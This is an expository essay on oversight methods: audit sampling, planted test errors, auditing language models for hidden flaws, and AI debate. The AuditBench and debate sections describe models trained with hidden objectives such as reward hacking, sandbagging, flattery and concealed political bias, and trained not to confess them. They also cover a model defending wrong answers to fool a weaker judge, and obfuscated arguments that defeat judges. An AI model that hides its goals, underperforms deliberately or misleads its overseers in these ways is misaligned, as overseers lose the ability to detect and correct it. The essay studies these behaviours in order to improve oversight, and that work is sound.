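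A low audit rate can therefore deter nearly all shirking while finding very few errors. At a 5% rate, auditors never see 95% of the honest mistakes. A single disastrous judgment has a 95% chance of going unaudited, and fining the rater afterwards will not undo the harm. In the tree of raters, the expert judges 20 items, all of which the upper reviewers have already judged. Even if she agrees with all 20 of their judgments, the 95% upper confidence limit on their error rate is about 14%.

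To show that failures are rare, the developer needs a much larger sample. If failures occur at a rate *r*, and auditors examine *n* randomly chosen cases, the probability that they see no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the developer must make this probability 5% or less. For a rate of 1 in 10,000,

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean audits. At 20 minutes each, these take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Dividing 3 by the target rate is a quicker way to get the same number of audits. The rule also works in reverse, so a pharmacist who finds no dangerous answers in a random sample of 2,000 can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 670.

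All 30,000 audits have to be clean. If one reveals a failure, the developer needs about 47,000 audits, with no second failure, to make the same claim. Auditors also have to recognise every failure they see. If they notice only 80%, the developer needs 37,500 audits instead of 30,000, and if the auditors share the raters' misconception about ibuprofen, no number of audits is enough. The developer can estimate what auditors miss by planting known errors among the cases.

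Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions about drugs will give about 100 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the developer would need about 3 million audits with no failures, or a million hours of work. The result would still apply only to the kinds of question in the sample and the version of the chatbot that answered them.

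Auditors can find more failures for the same money by checking the cases where they expect them, such as every answer that mentions a blood thinner. But the failure rate among suspicious cases is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest. The same limit applies to the 138 coding problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. To both catch errors and learn how common they are, a developer can spend part of the budget on suspicious cases and part on a random sample, and keep the two sets of results separate.

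### When another audit stops paying for itself

An extra audit is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. It prevents harm by correcting errors and deterring shirking, and both benefits shrink as the developer adds audits.

Corrections are the easier part to calculate. Suppose a share *e* of judgments are wrong, a reviewer corrects a share *d* of the errors she sees and overturns a share *f* of the correct judgments, and each wrong judgment does *L* dollars of harm. A review that costs *c* is worthwhile if

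[*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*]*L* > *c*.

The pharmacists who then reviewed all the raters' judgments had a *d* of 80% and an *f* of 2%. If each review takes 20 minutes and costs $20, the condition shows how harmful an error must be to justify each round of review.

| Review | Error rate before | Error rate after | Worthwhile if an error does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | 3.8% | about $320 |
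| Second | 3.8% | 2.7% | about $1,800 |
| Third | 2.7% | 2.5% | about $10,000 |

If a wrong judgment does $1,000 of harm, the developer should stop after one review. If the pharmacists share misconceptions, the harm must be even greater to justify a second or third review.

Deterrence has a more abrupt limit. Once *p*(*d* − *f*)*P* is comfortably above *g* for nearly everyone, almost no shirking is left to deter, and further audits help only by correcting errors. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might have achieved most of the benefit in Indonesia, and the cost of auditing rises roughly in proportion to the number of audits. Suppose a 50% chance had achieved 80% of the reduction in theft. It would have saved $374 per village at a cost of about $168. Raising the chance to 100% would have cost another $168 and saved only another $94, even though auditing every village would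 still have saved more on average ($468) than it cost ($335). So the developer should compare the cost of the next audit with the benefit it adds, not with the average benefit of the audits so far.

Deciding whether to add another layer at the top is harder, because someone must estimate how often the current top layer is wrong. In the tree, though, the top layer reviews so few items that checking it takes little time. The developer could hire three experts and have each spend a full day on each of the 20 items. This would take 480 hours, compared with about 14,000 hours for everyone below. Because those few judgments set the standard for 160,000 others, spending money on getting them right probably helps more than adding a layer of ordinary reviewers.

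### The expert, the draw and the penalties

Three careful experts can still all be wrong about the same thing, so the developer has to trust their accuracy. But because there are only three, the developer can choose them well, give them time and reference books, and ask them to write down their reasons for outsiders to read. It could not afford to do any of this for 8,000 raters.

The developer must also trust that nobody can predict the draw. A rater who learns which of her 20 items her superior will judge can read that one carefully and guess on the rest. In Gujarat, the colleges' visits came without warning, but auditors arranged their own visits to the factories in advance, so a factory could have run its pollution controls just for the day, as Duflo and colleagues note. A developer can avoid having to keep the sample secret by drawing it only after the raters have submitted their work.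 Raters then wait longer for their results, and whoever makes the draw could still steer it away from friends. A public source of random numbers, such as a lottery drawn after the deadline, would let outsiders confirm that this had not happened.

Finally, somebody has to impose the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could make credible threats because it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment, whereas Indonesian officials rarely faced prosecution. A developer can easily dismiss one careless rater, but if an audit a week before a release shows that a third of the raters are guessing, dismissing them all would delay the release. Raters who expect the developer to back down have little reason to fear an audit, even if the expert is accurate and the selection is random.

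## Testing auditors with planted errors

An expert who re-examines a rater's work has to find the right answers herself. She can avoid this by slipping in cases whose answers she already knows. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, introduces the idea with a story about a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the money in the till with each night's bills and report any mismatch. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting a match fails in the same way. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but none to count either.

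Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is unless he counts. Ann can judge his report without counting, because she knows whether she took money.

Under this deal, Bob loses his wage for reporting the truth if a waiter steals on a night when Ann takes nothing. Bob can't tell whether Ann or the waiter took the money, so he will still report mismatches as long as Ann takes it more often. But whenever his report surprises her, Ann should still do a second audit by counting the till herself.

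### Rahman's contract

The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday effort worth $1, and watching him costs Robinson the same. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk with probability 1 − μ. Robinson earns 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking. A report that doesn't match the owner's instruction earns nothing.

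With μ at 0.95, Robinson gets about $1.05 for correctly reporting work and $20 for correctly reporting shirking. The table compares his options, valuing the effort he saves at $1.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports what he sees | 0.95 × $1.05 + 0.05 × $20 = $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Reports work without watching | 0.95 × $1.05 = $1 | $1 | $2 |
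| Reports shirking without watching | 0.05 × $20 = $1 | $1 | $2 |

Robinson does equally well whether he watches or reports blindly. The owner can make watching the better choice by raising both payments. If both rise by 10%, watching is worth $2.20 and reporting blindly is worth $2.10.

The required payment for finding a planted lapse grows without limit as planted lapses become rarer. If the owner told Friday to shirk only once in 1,000 times, Robinson would have to earn $1,000 for catching it. His average pay would still be $2, but the owner must be able to afford the $1,000, and Robinson must believe that he will get it. An owner who can pay at most $50 for one report has to plant lapses in at least 2% of cases. By the same trade-off, less frequent audits require larger fines.

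The contract also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner told him to do. Friday can then shirk every time and Robinson can report whatever the owner expects, so both avoid the effort. Rahman replies that Robinson may ignore what Friday tells him, so keeping the secret is still an equilibrium. This defense is weak when both men gain by talking, and Rahman concedes that the contract is vulnerable to collusion.

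Rahman also answers the worry that some of the monitor's lapses will escape every test. If Robinson cuts a corner in a way that nobody could detect from his reports, whatever Friday does, then his reports must be as informative as before, so he still catches Friday as often. For example, a pharmacist who skims the chatbot's answers but spots every dangerous combination of drugs is doing what the developer needs.

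### Known answers among the raters' questions

People who run data-labelling projects have long mixed in items with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to raters who compare chatbot answers. A golden question must have an answer that is certain, and it must look like the other questions, or raters will answer only the golden questions carefully. Meeting both conditions is hard because many comparisons are matters of taste, with no clearly correct answer.

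Liu and colleagues use a reward model to choose the questions, picking the comparisons where it is most confident about which answer people prefer. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

They tried the method on 90 annotators. Some saw golden questions chosen in this way, and others saw an older kind of check, an explicit instruction to pick, say, the first option. With both kinds, annotators who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed at least one, but the gap was larger with the realistic golden questions. An explicit instruction is easy to spot, and even an annotator who reads very little can follow it.

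But a reward model can learn its raters' misconceptions, so a rater who knows that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin might fail a golden question by answering correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the model's choices, which would help if the experts know about the interaction.

Raters also adapt to the test. As the number of golden questions grows, a careful rater becomes surer of passing, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. In Liu and colleagues' model, the developer's loss from not being able to observe her effort shrinks, at worst, roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 to 100 would cut the loss by a little more than half. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that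 workers come to recognise repeated questions and flag them, so reusing a small set is risky.

### False bombs in passengers' bags

Airports have tested this method on a far larger scale. Many insert stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, she learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the planted image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further, much as Ann counts the till. Planted images also keep screeners alert, since people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

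Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 of these tests. They did better on the planted images, and their detection rate on those rose to around 90% over the four years.

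Screeners who found more planted images tended to do better in the covert tests. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The planted-image scores therefore helped distinguish good screeners from poor ones, but they overestimated how many real items the screeners would find.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything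 else were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Visible flaws therefore probably explain little of the gap between planted images and covert tests. Screeners may have become familiar with the stored images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. The covert testers may also have hidden their items unusually well, in which case screeners would do better against real smugglers than the 79% figure suggests.

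Buser and colleagues could not measure how often screeners raised false alarms, because many alarms on ordinary bags were for things like oversized bottles and the system kept only total counts. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored perfectly on the planted images. Rahman's contract guards against this by also paying Robinson for correctly reporting that work was done. A developer testing a pharmacist can guard against it by planting answers known to be right as well as ones known to be wrong.

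### Models with a hidden flaw

AI researchers plant flaws in whole models by having one team train a model with a hidden flaw, which others who don't know what it is then try to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe two such exercises from 2025 in *AuditBench*. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from its training process instead of doing what the scores were meant to reward. In an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough. People can do each exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

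To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and trained 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 flaws, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that cheat on their tests. Each flaw appeared in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the flaw and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the flaw, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools.

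| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write a user's messages | 53.2% |
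| Chat, plus a helper model that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The honesty tool hindered the agent because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. Other tools that examined a model's internals helped in some cases. On one model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight when it also had a tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity.

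Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Some models had learned it from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The agent found the flaw in 51.3% of runs on those models, averaged across tools. Other models had learned the same flaws from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On those, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A developer who had tested the agent only on the easier models would have expected more than twice the success rate it had on the harder ones.

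Even the lower figure comes from a fairly generous test. The agent knew that each model had a flaw and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and each false lead takes time to investigate. But stronger models than Haiku 4.5 were already available when Sheshadri and colleagues published their results, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

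### How many planted cases are enough

Planted cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), 45 of every 385 items in a labelling project, or about 12%, had known answers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, derived a rule of thumb for workers who estimate numbers such as prices. If the employer judges each worker on known items alone and uses the result to correct that worker's bias, the best number of known items is about the square root of the total the worker answers. That is 10 in 100, but only 100 in 10,000.

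To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, a developer can use the usual formula for estimating a proportion. If she catches a share *d* of the planted errors, and the developer wants to know her true rate to within *m* with 95% confidence, the number of planted errors needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*².

If a pharmacist catches 80% of errors, estimating her catch rate to within five percentage points requires 246 planted errors. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes her 82 hours. The planted errors make up 11% of her work if she also reviews 2,000 real judgments, and 2.4% if she reviews 10,000. A developer who can accept a margin of ten points needs only 62 planted errors.

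Planting errors is most valuable when real errors are rare. If one judgment in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the pharmacist would have to review about 2.5 million judgments to encounter 246 real errors, and someone else would have to know which judgments were wrong.

Comparing individual reviewers also takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 214 images on average. The number rose as screeners improved, because their scores bunched together near the top. In the last six months of the data, it would have taken 324 images, and about four in five screeners had seen fewer.

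### From planted errors to real ones

A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors can be assumed to catch 80% of real ones only if the two are equally hard to find. Take the reviewer who faced 500 slips and 500 common misconceptions, and who caught 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions. Suppose the developer plants only slips, because they are easy to invent. She catches 90% of the planted errors and finds 500 real ones. The developer divides 500 by 0.9 and estimates that there were about 556 real errors, of which about 56 remain, when there were actually 1,000 and 500 remain.

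The same mistake would undermine a claim that failures are rare. If auditors notice 80% of planted failures but only half of the real ones, a developer needs about 60,000 clean audits, not 37,500, to show that fewer than one case in 10,000 is a failure.

Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. People also can't plant faults they haven't thought of. If a waiter pockets the cash for a meal and never writes a bill, the till will match the bills, and Bob will find nothing however carefully he counts. Ann could test him every night by taking money from the till and never learn about this kind of theft.

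Sheshadri and colleagues raise a related concern about their own models. A specific flaw that is deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces, and so be easier to find, than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. They also point out that an auditor may find a real problem that nobody planted, which complicates scoring because the benchmark gives credit only for the planted flaw.

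A developer can make the test more realistic by reusing real errors that were found in some other way. The 82 faulty coding problems that got past three of OpenAI's reviewers would make a demanding test if mixed with sound problems, though reviewers might recognise the ones that have since become public. Because earlier reviewers missed all 82, a new reviewer's score on them would probably understate the share of ordinary errors she catches. Her scores on invented slips and on these problems would at least give the developer a rough range for that share.

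### Whoever knows the answers

Planted errors remove the need for a second auditor, but the developer then relies on whoever planted them, whose job is easier than an auditor's. Ann doesn't need to be good at counting tills, because she knows what she took. Someone who has a correct warning about warfarin can turn it into false reassurance, even if she would never have noticed that error in a stranger's work. But the planter needs a correct answer to start from, so someone must have known about the drugs.

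Even the people who plant a flaw in an AI model have to check that it is there. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its flaw, and a language model judged whether the flaw appeared. A language model also decided whether the agent's guesses were right, so the 58% success rate depends on both kinds of judgment.

The person who plants the errors has to be honest too. Ann could avoid paying Bob's wage by falsely claiming that she had taken money on a night when he reported no mismatch. In the main model, Rahman rules this out by assuming that the owner's instructions are verifiable. In the restaurant, Ann could write down what she took and seal the note in an envelope before Bob starts counting.

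Rahman also explains why neither Robinson nor Friday could take the owner's place. If Robinson were the owner, he would have to pay Friday's wages himself, so he would never verify Friday's work once it was done. If Friday were the owner, he would be testing Robinson by giving himself instructions, which he could ignore to avoid paying Robinson. The planter therefore has to be a third party with no stake in the test's result. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the quality control team set the rules for choosing and hiding the items in the covert tests, and afterwards judged how difficult each test was. If the team had made the items easy to find, the screeners would have scored better and had no reason to complain.

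## Adversarial review and the judge who remains

Random audits and planted errors give a reviewer a reason to look for faults, but a rival who wins when an answer turns out to be wrong already has one. If two rivals examine the same work, the person overseeing them doesn't have to search for errors and only has to decide who is right when they disagree. Computer scientists have found ways to make that decision very small.

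### Ten questions about 1,024 invoices

Suppose a shop owner pays two bookkeepers to add up the same 1,024 invoices, and they report different totals. To avoid adding up all the invoices herself, she asks each bookkeeper for the running total after invoice 512. If the figures differ, the bookkeepers diverged somewhere in the first 512 invoices; otherwise they diverged later. She then asks for the running total halfway through the disputed stretch, and keeps halving it in the same way.

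Each round halves the number of disputed invoices, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 to one. The bookkeepers might agree on the total after invoice 699 but not after invoice 700. The owner then adds invoice 700 to the agreed total to check their two answers, at least one of which must be wrong.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, developed this method for a weak computer that hands work to several stronger ones. The complete state of the program at a given step replaces the running total. Each server sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of that state, so it cannot later claim a different one. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is now used commercially to keep competing agents truthful.

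The owner gets the right total as long as at least one bookkeeper is honest, whereas a majority vote among ten bookkeepers needs at least six honest ones. An honest bookkeeper never has to defend a wrong figure, so she always wins the last step of a dispute, however cleverly her opponent lies. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verde* that if none is honest, the owner will still expose all but one and then accept the last one's wrong total. If they all report the same wrong total, the owner has no dispute to settle and checks nothing.

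Arun and colleagues adapted the method to companies that train AI models for a client. When two companies return different models, the referee finds the training step where the models diverged, then the single operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client has to pay at least two companies for the same work, but the total cost is less than ten times the cost of training once. A cryptographic proof of correct training would multiply the cost by at least 10,000.

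Arun and colleagues also had to stop honest companies from getting different results. Computers round numbers off, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. They wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, with about 60% overhead for a small language model. Nobody can do the same for human judgment. Two honest pharmacists may disagree about whether a warning is clear enough, and a search for the step where they diverged would then wrongly identify one of them as dishonest.

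The rivals and the referee must also agree beforehand on the starting state and the rule for getting from one step to the next. *Dave* (2024), another protocol of this kind, states this requirement explicitly. If the owner forgets to hand over a box of invoices, two honest bookkeepers will agree on a total that is too low.

Incentives can replace the assumption that somebody is honest. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) designed payments under which two self-interested parties both do the work properly, without the client verifying anything. They assume that each party pursues its own payoff, which would not be true of two servers with the same owner.

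### Two models argue before a person

Few of the things people want from an AI are calculations with agreed steps. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes a looser contest for the other cases. Two models take turns arguing for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and the developer trains the models to win. In the warfarin case, one model might argue that a few days of ibuprofen are fine. The other would quote the bleeding warning in the medicine's leaflet, which the judge can read without knowing anything about drug interactions.

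The case for debate rests partly on a theorem that a board game can illustrate. If a game has ten moves left and ten legal choices at each move, play can continue in ten billion ways. No spectator could examine them all to work out who is winning. But if two perfect players finish the game, the spectator only has to watch ten moves to find out, because each player has already looked for the other's mistakes.

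The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that can do only a modest amount of computing. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class called P. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

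The judge in the theorem never misapplies his own rule, but human judges do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare the judge to an amateur who can watch two professionals play Go and estimate which is better, though he could not play at their level. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), debate can work with human judges only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading them. No theorem about programs can establish this, because it is a claim about psychology.

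### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what went wrong when people with ordinary abilities debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers required each side to state its claims and object to specific claims made by its opponent. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the model when it makes a statement and let its opponent question the copy about what the statement meant.

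The researchers found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few false steps, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no factors below *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by repeated halving, just as the shop owner found invoice 700.

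The bookkeepers' dispute was easy to narrow down because the honest bookkeeper had done the same sum and knew the right running total at every point. An honest debater has not worked through her opponent's argument, and her reasons for rejecting its conclusion may be unrelated to its steps. For example, a pharmacist might know from long experience that a treatment is risky but be unable to say which of 200 plausible statements in its favour is false.

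The judge can look for the fault by checking steps at random. If one of the argument's 10,000 steps is false and he checks 20, his chance of finding it is 0.2%. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to him, because he would find nothing wrong with the steps he checked and the dishonest debater would insist that there was a mistake somewhere.

Judging a step correctly becomes harder too. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out two honest arguments. Each already had around 30 points, and the widest disagreement over any end point was between about 100% and 96% certainty. Few people can reliably tell 96% certainty from 99%, but if a conclusion needs 30 independent steps to hold, it is 74% certain when each step is 99% certain and only 29% certain when each is 96% certain.

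Barnes and Christiano say they could probably teach a judge to reject the argument about RSA-2048, because a proof that a number isn't prime looks so different from a claim about where its factors lie. They see no comparable difference in the physics debates. They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if either the debaters have enough computing power to find a flaw in it if there is one, or it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong.

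*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the need for unlimited computing in some cases. Under its protocols, the debater with the correct answer scores higher on average even when its computing time is limited. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model's short line of reasoning may become far too long to write out if a person must be able to judge every step. The debaters must then divide the problem into smaller and smaller parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

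In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability, so when it is the honest side it does not have to find the false claim. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process continues with that claim. In the RSA-2048 case, the estimator can call both statements doubtful. The prover doesn't know which is false either, so it cannot pick one and expect to win.

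An honest prover can rely on winning only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The 30-step argument is unstable, since lowering the probability of each step by three percentage points lowered the probability of the conclusion from 74% to 29%. An honest prover with no better argument may lose. The protocol therefore protects the judge from false claims but makes him reject some true ones, and the proof cannot establish how many important truths have only unstable arguments.

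### How well people and weaker models judge

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges had not read, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no arguments. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without arguments. Khan and colleagues also found that a more persuasive single adviser made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with the adviser more often.

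If an adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who simply believes it will be right only half the time, which is easy to improve on. Real models are right much more often. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a judge who always believes it will be too, and debate is useful only if it does better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones that chose for themselves which answer to defend. Adding an opponent gave no consistent overall advantage. Judges did better when the stronger model was wrong, but they also rejected some correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

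Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had outperformed judges who were just told a modern frontier model's preferred answer. They also reanalysed a well-known 2022 result in which people who chatted with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. The successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and trusted the model on the rest. That advantage would disappear once the model knew everything they did.

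In their own first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model whose initial answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's initial 75%. In the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, people reached the right answer only 72 times. In 20 of those 72, the model's replies switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from information in them.

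Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, in effect a very short debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did do better where the model had been wrong, which is where oversight is needed, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw answers by a GPT-4 model that were again right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. Ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answers also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered the others' scores.

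Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some increase is understandable, since participants knew the model was usually right and could easily find support for some of its claims. But good research should on average reduce confidence in a wrong answer, and theirs increased it, even when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

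A developer can hide the model's preferred answer until the judge has decided, much as OpenAI's engineers had to form a view of each coding task before seeing the automated analysis. This doesn't always work, because a judge can often guess the model's answer. For example, someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release can guess what the model would say about its own safety.

The models in these experiments are old. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) provides more recent evidence, though its judges are models instead of people. A strong model defended its answer to an exam question, and a judge model, usually a weaker one, could challenge the answer before accepting or rejecting it. The table shows how often the judge accepted the original answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder still.

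| Questions | Model that answers | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

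The judges' approval was informative on the science questions. On the harder exam, Haiku 4.5 judged the same model in the same way but accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct.

The researchers also told Sonnet 4.6 to deliberately defend wrong answers. Haiku 4.5, the judge, accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 of 198 when they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing. These rates are low, but a model trained to win arguments might do considerably better than one that was only instructed to do so.

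### Accepting an answer only after enough checks

In these simulations, the judge could accept an argument because it seemed convincing. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter procedure for human judges, in which only passed checks count. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model does. The procedure needs no rival and doesn't assume the model is honest.

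Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she does carry it out properly. If every botched check passes, which is the worst case, a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after each pass. She rejects the claim after a single failure. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, she accepts only once the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to her questions and she stops as soon as the score reaches 20.

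The procedure works well when a single check has a good chance of exposing any error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers. Multiplying them again by hand is slow and error-prone, but a randomised shortcut called Freivalds' check catches a wrong product at least half the time. Each pass then roughly doubles the score, so five passes are enough. With the error rates Zhang and colleagues assumed, a wrong product passes all five checks at most 3.3% of the time. One complete recalculation with the same total effort would miss a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in the longer task.

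Repeated checking works badly when each check covers only a small part of the claim. In another example, a model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The organiser checks one requirement at random each time. If the schedule violates only one requirement and she carries out 90% of her checks properly, it passes each check with probability 0.991. She needs 332 passed checks in a row to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and misses the fault at most 1% of the time.

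A longer review isn't always safer, because each extra check is another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If every botched check wrongly rejects the schedule, a correct one has a 90% chance of passing about 300 checks only if the organiser botches fewer than one check in roughly 2,800.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the procedure on people. Its limits on error must hold at every point in the review, even when a model gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate across many reviewers is therefore not enough. The records that the organiser checks against could also be wrong, and for many claims nobody can write the list of checks. A pharmacist can check every pair of drugs in an answer against a database, but no list has a known chance of exposing other errors in medical advice.

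### Which questions are left for the judge

Rivalry and small checks save the judge time. The shop owner settles a dispute over 1,024 invoices by checking one addition, and the judge in the warfarin case reads one line. If only one small question per dispute reaches the top layer, the experts there can spend an hour on each question.

For calculations, this comes close to ending the regress. In Strulovici's chain, testing an accusation meant paying another reviewer, but the shop owner can test one herself, and anyone who doubts her can repeat the addition.

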